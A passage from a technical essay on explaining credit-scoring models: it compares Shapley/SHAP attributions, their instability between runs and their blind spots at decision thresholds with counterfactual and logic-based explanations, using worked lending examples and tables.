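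The argument also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary in a window around the applicant's value, and some reference values must lie outside that window. A single training record outside it is enough. Second, the lender's type of model must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the window with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Tree ensembles don't strictly meet this assumption because their output changes in steps, but the argument works for them too.

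Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour inside the window, some model has both. To build it, let the score depend on utilization alone. Completeness makes the attribution equal to

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The model's behaviour near the applicant determines f(x), but changing the model elsewhere changes the average E[f(X)]. The difference f(x) − E[f(X)] can therefore take any value while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. By linearity, the result also holds for models that have other features.

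Suppose an analyst sees only the +0.09 and has to judge whether risk rises with utilization near 0.9. Whatever rule she follows, she must treat A and B alike. If she answers "rises" with probability h, she is right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean when they write that such methods can do no better than random guessing.

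This is a worst-case result. A rule counts as successful only if it works for every model in the class, and lenders may never train anything like model A. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues worked out an average case for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. They found that for suitable references the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves. They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets, one of them on credit approval, and three image data sets, training ten neural networks on each.

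For each record and feature, the researchers made 20 copies with the feature shifted by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network on all of them. The outputs showed whether the average output was higher above the feature's current value than below it, and whether the feature affected the output unusually strongly. The researchers then tried to answer the same two questions from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of a record, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

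These experiments test SHAP for something its definition does not guarantee, since a comparison with distant records has no particular reason to match a local trend. But people do use SHAP to infer local trends, and the results show that training a model in the ordinary way does not make this use reliable.

Despite the theorem, attributions can reveal a model's behaviour in some cases. For a linear model, they reveal it exactly. The slope always shows reliably whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It has limits, for which Bilodeau and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), and it can mislead about larger changes. At u = 0.9, the slope of model A correctly predicts that a small repayment raises the risk, but paying off the whole card would reduce the risk to zero.

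Another approach removes the distant reference. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces missing features with random values close to the applicant's own, and credits each feature with the amount by which fixing it reduces the variance of the output. Changes to the model far from the applicant then have almost no effect on the credits. However, the credits don't show the direction of a feature's effect. For a linear model with independent perturbations, a feature's credit has the size w²·Var(X), where w is its weight, so utilization gets the same credit whether the modelled risk is 0.1u or −0.1u. An applicant would learn that utilization matters near her current value, but not whether to raise or lower it.

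### Credit for a feature that could not matter

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use logic to ask which of a person's feature values guarantee the model's output. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

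A regression tree in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how this conflicts with Shapley values. With its features labelled as credit data, the tree gives every new customer a score of 1. Existing customers score −0.5 with a clean record and 1.5 with a late payment. Half of all applicants are new, half have a late payment, and the two are independent, so interventional and conditional attributions agree. The applicant in this example is new and has a late payment on her file.

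| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| New customer | 1 |
| Late payment | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

If her status as a new customer enters first, it adds 0.25 to her score and the late payment then adds nothing. If the late payment enters first, it adds 0.5 and her status then subtracts 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, the attributions are 0 for being new and +0.25 for the late payment, even though being new determined her score whether or not she had paid late.

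The late payment gets its credit from the order in which it enters before her status is known, because the average then includes existing customers. Being new gets zero because two effects cancel. A different reference may not help. Measured from an existing customer with a clean record, the late payment gets 1.0 and being new gets 0.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that irrelevant features can get nonzero Shapley values, that relevant ones can get zero, and that both can happen in the same explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a function and a record for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest value. These results are about exactly computed values, whereas much of the earlier criticism, as *Explainability is NOT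 a Game* (2023) points out, was aimed at the approximations in practical tools.

The replies from SHAP's defenders are known mostly through the critics' accounts. Defenders object that the critics' examples may be rare, and that the first ones treated class labels as quantities. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that the early examples are open to the objection about labels. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with models that have numerical outputs, including a continuous one with two features. Whenever the first feature equals 1, that model's output is 1 whatever the second is, but for a record with both features at 1, the SHAP scores are 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. These models answer the objection about labels, but they don't establish how often such cases occur in models that lenders use.

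A deeper objection is that relevance and Shapley values are different measures, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that crucial features can get a value of zero, and that features with no use in explaining or changing a prediction can get the largest value. This restates the mismatch more forcefully but doesn't answer the objection. The late payment does change the average score when the customer's status is unknown, so the null-player axiom gives no reason to expect a zero. The critics have a stronger case against the usual interpretation of the numbers. For example, a notice telling the new customer that her late payment raised her score, and that being new made no difference, would be false.

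Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", which points to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They respond that popularity cannot establish rigour. A successful discovery would be better evidence than a citation count, but it would show only that SHAP helped researchers find something worth testing. SHAP can do that without describing any single prediction correctly.

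### Dividing up a guarantee

The critics do not reject Shapley's averaging. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) puts the blame entirely on the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that replacing Shapley values with other indices can also give unsatisfactory results. The value function that Létoffé and colleagues favour in 2026 ignores average scores:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values in } S \text{ guarantee the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

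In the example, knowing that the applicant is new guarantees a score of 1, but knowing about the late payment does not, so being new gets an attribution of 1 and the late payment gets 0. A feature now gets an attribution of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The new numbers, however, have no sign and are unrelated to the size of the score, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. If the output is the refusal itself, the three features of the woman refused by the invented lender again get a third each. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real person could have.

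A second version checks the guarantee only against a sample of records, such as the training data. This avoids impossible people but brings back the problem of exact matching. If nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact income, her income alone counts as a guarantee, because no record contradicts it.

Computing exact guarantees can also be slow. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no measure that respects relevance can be fast in general, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the values by sampling, and uses the second version of the guarantee for complex models. It took 1.9 seconds per record on one income data set, compared with 3.4 for SHAP, and 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP.

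They compared the two programs' rankings on 11 data sets, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on the income data and 0 on the digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is an overstatement given the high agreement on the iris data. The comparison confirms that the measures differ in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is better for a given purpose. In a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) went further and called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP a "myth".

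### The same applicant, explained twice

The attributions discussed so far are computed exactly. In practice, programs usually estimate them, and a second run can give a different result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results differ between runs.

Randomness can affect a SHAP attribution at three points. Training the model again may produce a different model of similar accuracy. SHAP then fills in missing features from a random sample of background records, often only 100. When there are many features, it also evaluates only a random selection of the possible feature sets. Hwang and colleagues varied the training and the background sample separately, with five runs of each, and compared every pair of runs. They did not fully control the random choice of feature sets.

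They used four data sets: two on credit, German Credit (988 people, 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people, 10 features), one on diabetes and one on income. The models ranged from single decision trees to a transformer, a type of neural network. They measured the distance between the two lists of numbers, the overlap between their top three features, and the similarity of their full rankings.

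The explanations looked stable by the first measure, since with 100 background records the distances almost never exceeded what a random benchmark would produce. The feature rankings were less stable. With the trained transformer held fixed, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9 percent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4 percent on German Credit. For two thirds of the people in Give Me Some Credit, the larger data set, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. The top three features differed in 49 percent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit and in 28 percent on German Credit. Small errors can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal, and a notice that lists the main reasons in order would magnify those errors.

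One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk. One run gave her credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, and another gave savings, checking account and credit history. Across five runs, the rank of existing credits ranged from second to eleventh. She was an extreme case; for the median applicant in that data set, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But explanations were sometimes unstable even when the prediction was confident, and in the larger credit data set some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

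Retraining generally mattered more than resampling the background on the small data sets, and less on the large ones. A retrained model is a different model, so its explanation may rightly differ. If the lender means to compare the applicant with the whole training population, changes caused by resampling are estimation error, and more computing reduces them. Raising the background sample from 100 to 1,600 records cut disagreement about the top three features on Give Me Some Credit from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, using all the training records cut it to about zero.

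A remedy that takes less computation can hide the problem. Hwang and colleagues also summarized the background with 100 representative records found by clustering. Repeated runs then agreed closely with each other, but they could still differ from the explanation based on all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of these explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6 percent for ordinary random samples.

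Hwang and colleagues recommend running the program several times and reporting the spread. This takes little time for a single refusal, since explaining the decisions for 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Some models don't need sampling. Linear models have the formula given earlier, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles under one value function.

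### Asking the model directly

An exactly computed attribution shows only how Shapley's rule divides the difference between two stated outputs of a model, given a stated way of filling in missing features. Kumar and colleagues made a similar point in 2020 when they advised using Shapley explanations only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Answering most other questions about the model's behaviour requires running it on other records or searching its rules.

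| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| How does Shapley's rule divide the gap between her score and the reference score? | An exact attribution |
| What would her score be with a utilization of 0.8? | One run of the model |
| Does her score rise or fall around her current utilization? | Runs at several nearby values, or the slope for very small changes |
| Do any changes to these features within a given range affect her score? | Many runs, or a proof from the model's rules |
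| Which of her values guarantee the result, and what is the smallest change that would alter it? | A systematic search of the model's rules |

The first few runs add almost no work for a lender's system, which scores applicants all day. Broad questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether ten features together can move the output by 1 percent, when each may change by 5 percent, with a detection rate above 90 percent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

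Vidal and Ferry describe solvers that search using the model's own rules and can prove that they have found the smallest change. Common shortcuts that follow the slope offer no such proof, and can miss a valid change or recommend one far larger than necessary. Solvers are practical for random forests and boosted trees, the ensembles that some lenders use. For neural networks, Marques-Silva rates the methods available up to 2022 for finding guarantees as ineffective in practice.

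## From a risk score to an accept-or-reject decision

A threshold turns a continuous risk score into a decision to accept or reject. A change in the score, whatever its size, affects the decision only if the score crosses the threshold. An attribution can therefore divide the score correctly among the features and still give the largest value to one that had no effect on the rejection.

### Three systems with the same weights

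Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with three small systems. Each has three yes/no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, which are all 1 for the applicant and all 0 for the reference record. The decision is 1 whenever the score is at least 1. In credit terms, let A₁ be a bankruptcy, A₂ a court judgment and A₃ high utilization, and let a decision of 1 be a refusal.

One of the systems computes the score as

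$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

The applicant scores 22. The table lists what each feature adds to the score, and to the decision, in each of the six orders.

| Order of entry | Added to the score by A₁, A₂, A₃ | Added to the decision by A₁, A₂, A₃ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1, 1, 20 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1, 11, 10 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1, 1, 20 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11, 1, 10 | 0, 1, 0 |
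| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11, 11, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11, 11, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Average | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

High utilization gets the largest share of the score because it multiplies the effect of the other two features. But it never changes the decision, because it adds nothing without a bankruptcy or a judgment, and with either of them the score has already reached 1. If the applicant paid off her cards, she would score 2 and the lender would still refuse her.

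Dividing the decision instead of the score corrects this, because utilization then gets zero. But the new weights don't show whether the applicant would get the loan if only one entry were missing from her file. Suppose another lender computes the score as A₁A₂, so that it refuses only people with both a bankruptcy and a judgment. The weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the applicant would now get the loan if either entry were missing, whereas under the earlier rule both would have to be missing.

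In the remaining system, a feature with a weight of zero can reverse the decision. For yes/no features, its score simplifies to

$$(1-A_3)(A_1-A_2)^2+A_1A_2A_3$$

This equals 1 for someone with only a bankruptcy, only a judgment, or all three features, and 0 for everyone else. Adding utilization last turns an acceptance into a refusal, and adding it second does the reverse. Each happens in two of the six orders, and utilization has no effect in the other two, so its average effect is zero and the weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Yet this applicant would be accepted if she lowered her utilization, or if either of the other two entries were removed.

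No sensible lender would accept people with both a bankruptcy and a judgment while refusing those with only one. A lender can prevent such behaviour by making its model monotone, so that raising a given feature never lowers the risk in some records and raises it in others. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from the US bank Wells Fargo for producing refusal reasons, uses a monotone neural network in its case study. In a monotone model, a feature's contributions to the decision all have the same sign, so an average of zero means that the feature never changes the decision between the two records. The confusion between the "either" and "both" rules remains, because each rule is monotone.

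### One applicant, six thresholds

The same confusion arises in the simplest credit models. The woman in the invented lender example has log odds of −1.4, which is 0.80 above the average record. A missed payment adds 0.40, utilization adds 0.30 and a short credit history adds 0.10. If six lenders used this model with different thresholds and all refused her, her score attributions would be the same at each.

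| Refuses above | Default risk at threshold | Shares of the refusal: payment, utilization, history | Which features would have to be average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.45 | 19.0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any one |
| −1.65 | 16.1% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Payment or utilization |
| −1.75 | 14.8% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Payment, or both of the others |
| −1.85 | 13.6% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Payment and one of the others |
| −1.95 | 12.5% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Payment and utilization |
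| −2.15 | 10.4% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | All three |

She would have needed one better entry to get the loan from the most lenient lender and three from the strictest, but the attributions for the refusals are identical.

The shares repeat down the table because every decision rule has the same Shapley values as its mirror image. The mirror image of a rule v is v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S). A set of features is enough to cause a refusal under v* exactly when changing that set would have been enough to avoid one under v. A feature adds the same amount under v in a given order as it adds under v* in the reverse order, so its average over all orders is the same for both rules. Shapley values of a decision therefore cannot show whether a feature was sufficient for the refusal or merely necessary.

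This calculation is older than explainable AI. It is also known as the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voters' power, as Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) mention in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. Here the features have 40, 30 and 10 votes, and the threshold sets the number needed for a refusal. When more than 75 votes are needed, a refusal requires all three features, so even the one with 10 votes can block it. In a linear model with a single reference record, a feature with more votes never gets a smaller share of the refusal. For the top feature in the score to have no effect on the decision, features must interact.

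Running the system with neither feature, with each alone and with both can show whether either feature is enough for a refusal or both are needed. If v is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither) is −1 when either feature is enough and +1 when both are needed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of fast models that make decisions from text, recommends a four-query test of this kind to check whether a pair of features is redundant or works only in combination. However, the number of pairs grows quickly as features are added, and testing pairs can miss rules that depend on three features together.

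### How counterfactual explanations work

The last column of the table contains counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define one as a set of features E that meets two conditions. Changing every feature in E reverses the decision, and changing only some of them does not. The changed features take values chosen in advance, such as the population average, and all the others keep the applicant's values. If C is the decision system, I the applicant's record and I′(E) the record after the change, then

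$$C(I'(E))\neq C(I)\quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E'))=C(I)\ \text{ for every } E'\subsetneq E$$

The second condition excludes unnecessary features. At the lender that refuses scores above −1.65, changing both the missed payment and her history would get the woman accepted, but changing the payment alone is enough, so her history does not belong in the explanation.

With many features, checking every set takes too long. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search that always extends the set with the lowest risk score found so far. At the lender that refuses above −1.85, it runs as follows:

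1. It changes each feature alone. The missed payment brings the score down to −1.8, utilization to −1.7 and history to −1.5. All three scores are still too high.
2. It extends the best of these. Changing the payment and utilization gives −2.1, and changing the payment and history gives −1.9. Both are low enough, and neither set contains a smaller one that works, so it records both.
3. It returns to the sets that are left. Changing utilization and history gives −1.8, which is too high, and adding the payment would only enlarge a set it has already recorded.

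The user can also assign each feature a cost. The search then favours sets that reduce the score most per unit of cost, and an infinite cost keeps a feature such as age out of the explanation. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, 30 by default, so it may not find every explanation.

Another version looks for the smallest change in the values themselves. At the lender that refuses above −1.45, the woman needs to lower her score by 0.05. She could do this by reducing her utilization from 60 to 55 percent or by adding two and a half years of credit history. This is more useful to her than learning that an average utilization of 30 percent would have been enough. But someone has to decide how many points of utilization equal a year of history before the changes can be compared to find the smallest. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that the best-known method of this kind, proposed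 by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, needs a model with computable slopes and does not work with categorical features.

Counterfactual explanations are closely related to the guarantees described earlier, which are the smallest sets of feature values that fix the output whatever the other values are. Létoffé and colleagues use the name "contrastive explanation" for a smallest set of features that can change the output if they are free to take any value. Each kind of set can be worked out from the other, because every contrastive set must share at least one feature with every guarantee. For the lender that refuses above −1.75, if each feature can take only the woman's value or the average, her missed payment guarantees a refusal when combined with either her utilization or her history. To break both guarantees, she must change either the payment or both utilization and history, which are the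 two explanations in the table.

### Four refused loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for the same effects in data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from 12 features, using 70 percent of a set of 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest. A simulated lender then refused every remaining applicant whose predicted risk was above 23 percent. The researchers explained four of these refusals, computing SHAP values for the decision rather than the score so that the difference between the two would not affect the comparison.

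The loan amount received the largest weight in all four cases. Loan 1, an application for $28,000, would have been accepted with an average loan amount. Several combinations would also have been enough, such as an average income with an average length of credit history. These made up its six explanations. Loan 4 had the same most important features by SHAP value but 15 explanations, and only the loan amount was also an explanation for Loan 1. An average income alone would have been enough for Loan 4, but not for Loan 1.

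The researchers then allowed only the loan amount and income to change for Loan 4, since an applicant might ask for less money or report another source of income. Each feature got a weight of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When the researchers lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, to 20.5 percent, the applicant had to change both, but each weight was still 0.5. An applicant who saw only the weights could not tell that the lower threshold required two changes instead of one.

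The study shows that the problem occurs in a model fitted to real data, but not how often, because the researchers examined only four refusals and chose the threshold themselves. Lending Club had issued all of these loans. The explanations are also flawed because the method treats the amount borrowed and the monthly installment as separate features, even though the amount determines the installment when every loan has the same rate and term. Its explanation that Loan 1 was too large therefore describes a smaller loan with the original installment, which could not exist. The conclusion still holds in this case, since a lower installment would reduce the predicted risk further, but in another model a smaller loan amount and a lower installment could change the risk in opposite directions.

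### Probabilities or log odds

Refusing everyone with a risk above 19 percent is the same as refusing everyone with log odds above −1.45. Decision attributions and counterfactual explanations with preset values are therefore the same on both scales. Score attributions can differ because they depend on averages and differences of scores.

In the earlier example from Sudjianto and Burakov, log-odds scores of 0 and 4 average 2, but averaging their probabilities and converting back to log odds gives 1.05. The averages differ because the curve that converts log odds to probabilities flattens near 0 and 100 percent. Raising the log odds from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points of risk, while raising them from 4 to 5 adds only one.

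The choice between log odds and probability can reverse the overall direction of an explanation. Suppose half of a comparison group has log odds of −4 (a risk of 1.8 percent) and half has log odds of 0 (50 percent). The group's average is −2 in log odds and 25.9 percent in risk. An applicant with log odds of −1.5 has a risk of 18.2 percent, so she is 0.5 above the average in log odds but 7.7 percentage points below it in risk. A lender with a threshold of 15 percent would refuse her. Her log-odds attributions add up to a disadvantage, but her probability attributions add up to an advantage, so a refusal notice based on the probability attributions would explain why she was safer than average.

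For the woman in the running example, the choice of scale makes almost no difference. Her risk is 9.8 percentage points higher than the average record's. The missed payment contributes 4.9 points, utilization 3.7 and history 1.2, and these shares of the total are nearly the same in log odds. With a single reference record, the total always has the same sign on both scales. Lenders convert log odds to credit score points by multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, this multiplies every attribution by that factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

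Larger effects are possible in other models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their influence on a word that a language model had produced. Rankings based on the produced word's probability and on the logarithm of that probability had a correlation of only 0.47. This shows that a change of scale can change how inputs rank, but it isn't an estimate for credit models, which usually have two outcomes and far fewer inputs.

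Nair and colleagues prefer log odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, where the formula is likely to be simpler. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) explains that in a logistic regression, each feature's coefficient times its value is its exact contribution to the log odds. The probability is not a sum of such terms. This is a good reason for a modeller to choose log odds, but an applicant has no particular interest in which scale makes the formula simplest. There is also little evidence that log odds are better for users in general. In the audit of text-based decision models, switching to log odds brought no consistent improvement. Adding information about which pairs of features interact was more helpful for predicting how the models would respond to changes.

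### What each remedy leaves out

Attributing the decision removes features that move the score without taking it across the threshold. It also removes all information about size, so the shares add up to 1 whether an applicant missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. The shares do not show which changes would be enough to reverse the decision, and they can be hard to estimate. In a second study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a simulated advertiser targeted Facebook users according to the pages they had liked. For one user with 64 likes, the researchers ran SHAP on the decision five times, and only one page ranked in the top three every time. Getting the same top three in every run took eight times as many samples and 21 seconds a run. The search for counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second.

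Attributions based on guarantees give a set of features no credit unless it rules out every change of decision. Huang and colleagues try to recover some of the lost detail by giving partial credit according to how many decision-changing records the set rules out. They count only records in which no smaller set of changes would have been enough to change the decision. In their example, a decision changes only if at least two of three features change. One alternative record changes the first and second features, four change the first and third, and two change the second and third. The all-or-nothing rule gives each feature a third of the credit, while the new method divides it in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6. This separates features that were tied, but the number of alternative records depends on how many values each feature can take. A lender that recorded employment in ten categories instead of three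 could change employment's share of the credit without changing anyone's decision.

Counterfactual explanations identify changes that would have been enough to reverse the decision, and a complete list of them contains more information than the decision attributions. In a monotone model, the list determines the decision for every mixture of the applicant's values and the replacement values, so anyone who has it can calculate the shares. The six thresholds show that the list can't be calculated from the shares. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of features, and a lender that shows only one entry has to choose which. The list also depends on the replacement values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used values predicted from similar accepted applicants instead of averages, the loan amount disappeared from all the explanations, and low income alone was enough to explain each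 of the four refusals. Nair and colleagues add that the lender estimates the boundary between acceptance and refusal from data, so a change that only just crosses it might not be enough if the lender had trained its model on a slightly different sample.

A lender could instead keep the score attributions and also report how far the applicant was from the threshold, which many presentations omit. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed experts on European data protection law SHAP plots that start from an average "good credit" score of 0.7 and end at one applicant's score of 0.32. The system refused the applicant because 0.32 was lower than the corresponding "bad credit" score of 0.68, so the threshold was 0.5. Little more than half of the drop from 0.7 to 0.32 was enough for a refusal, but readers have to work that out. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which studies explanations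 written by language models, supplies the predicted risk and the decision threshold along with the three largest SHAP values.

For a linear model with one reference record, this is all an applicant needs. For example, at the lender that refuses scores above −1.85, the woman's score is 0.45 over the cutoff. No single contribution is that large, but the payment's contribution plus either of the others is larger. She can work out every row of the table this way.

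The method fails when features interact. In the system where the bankruptcy and the judgment each got 6 points and utilization got 10, the applicant scored 22, which put her 21 over the threshold. The bankruptcy and the judgment together account for only 12 points, yet removing both would bring her score to zero. Shanklin and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A short history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If she is 3.5 over the threshold, she would still be refused after correcting either one alone. Lowering her utilization or having a longer history would remove the full 4 and get her accepted.

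A lender that can give only one kind of explanation for a refusal should therefore give counterfactual ones, unless its model is simple enough for the contributions and the distance to the threshold to be reliable. Score attributions still have one advantage for a refused applicant, because they do not depend on the threshold. The woman's 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 were the same at all six lenders. If she applies elsewhere without knowing the next lender's threshold, or if her own lender may change its threshold, she can still see from those numbers which entries count most in this model.

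### When the outcome is a price

Nair and colleagues note that, under the US rules on refusals, an adverse action includes refusing to lend at all, and also refusing to lend the amount requested or on substantially the terms requested. A lender that uses the score to set an interest rate may have no threshold. Suppose it adds one percentage point of interest for every percentage point of default risk. The woman then pays 9.8 points more than the average applicant. The missed payment adds 4.9 points, utilization adds 3.7 and her short history adds 1.2. In this case, the attribution of her score is also an attribution of her interest rate. It should be calculated in probability rather than log odds, because the lender sets the rate from the probability.

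Methods designed for decisions fit prices poorly because they need a rule for when two outcomes count as different. Létoffé and colleagues treat two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. An average credit history would lower the woman's rate by about 1.5 points if nothing else changed. With a tolerance of 2 points, her history is irrelevant, and the other two features each get half the attribution. With a tolerance of 1 point, all three features are needed to guarantee her rate, and each gets a third. Her rate is the same in both cases, and neither division resembles how much each feature adds to it.

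Some prices do have thresholds. If the lender sorts applicants into a few risk bands and charges one rate in each, a change in the score affects the rate only when it moves someone into another band. An applicant near the edge of a band would again need to know which changes would move her across it. If the lender used hundreds of narrow bands, it could explain the rate using score attributions with little error.

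## Which applicants a refused applicant is compared with

An attribution divides the difference between two scores, so the reference determines what it explains. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) gives a credit example in which the usual reference makes the attribution explain the wrong thing. Watson trained a model on the German Credit data, using seven features: age, gender, marital status, job, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The model outputs the chance that an application succeeds, so a higher score is better. The average score is 0.70. The website that hosts the data recommends treating a bad loan as five times as costly as refusing a good one, and with those costs the best threshold is 0.74.

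Watson studied the 189 applicants who scored from 0.70 to just under 0.74. All of them missed the threshold, but none scored below the average of 0.70. Ordinary SHAP values compare each applicant with that average, so the attributions add up to between 0 and 0.04 and explain why a refused person scored slightly above average. Kumar and colleagues describe the question behind such values as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and add that there may be no possible applicant with the average score. Refused applicants would more likely ask why they scored lower than people who got a loan.

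Watson therefore compared them with the top quarter of applicants, who scored 0.76 or more. The attributions now added up to a shortfall. The pattern across features stayed much the same, because the borderline applicants were fairly typical on each feature.

One of the 189, whom Watson calls Ruth, scored 0.73. Watson compared her with successful applicants who shared her demographic characteristics. In log odds, her job added 0.128, the loan amount 0.061 and her savings 0.013, while her age subtracted 0.168 and the loan's duration 0.115. Gender and marital status got zero. Age had the largest negative attribution, but Ruth cannot change it. Watson singles out the duration, which is about twice the comparison group's average, because Ruth can ask for a shorter loan. She is only about 0.05 below the threshold in log odds, so a shorter loan might be enough, but only rerunning the model would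 confirm it. The zeros do not show that the model ignores gender and marital status, since everyone in the comparison group had the same values as Ruth.

### A single accepted record

Nair and colleagues built the comparison with an accepted applicant into their method for Wells Fargo. The lender picks a point xᴬ that its model would accept and subtracts that point's log odds from those of the refused applicant, xᴰ. It then divides the difference among the features using Shapley values with xᴬ as the fixed reference. For any model with two features, the first one gets

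$$E_1=\tfrac12\Bigl\{\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing feature 1 from the accepted applicant's value to the refused applicant's while feature 2 stays at the refused applicant's value. The second bracket is the same effect with feature 2 at the accepted applicant's value. Swapping the features gives E₂, and E₁ and E₂ add up to the whole gap. The calculation needs four scores for two features and eight for three.

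If the model is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, the formula reduces to

$$E_1=(x_1^D-x_1^A)\Bigl(b_1+b_{12}\,\frac{x_2^D+x_2^A}{2}\Bigr)$$

When two features interact, the contribution of one also depends on the reference applicant's value for the other. Suppose a missed payment adds 0.5 plus 1.0 times utilization to the log odds, and an applicant with one missed payment and 60 percent utilization is compared with someone who has missed none. The missed payment's contribution is 0.9 if that person's utilization is 20 percent and 1.1 if it is 60 percent.

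Nair and colleagues discuss several positions for the accepted point. The table shows three of them for the woman refused by the invented lender. She has one missed payment, 60 percent utilization and five years of history. The assumed median is zero for missed payments and equals the average for each of the other two features.

| Accepted point | Its score | Missed payment | Utilization | History |
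|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best values: none missed, 0%, 30 years | −3.00 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| Medians: none missed, 30%, 10 years | −2.30 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Nearest by utilization alone: one missed, 55%, 5 years | −1.45 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |

Nair and colleagues say it is common to compare applicants with the best or nearly the best values. Almost no borrower has all of these values, and against them the woman's short history counts as much as her missed payment, though it was a minor factor against the median record. Length of history would nearly always be among a young applicant's reasons for refusal, since nobody that age could have 30 years of it.

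They consider medians more reasonable. But a record made of medians may not match any real person, and a strict lender might refuse it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point.

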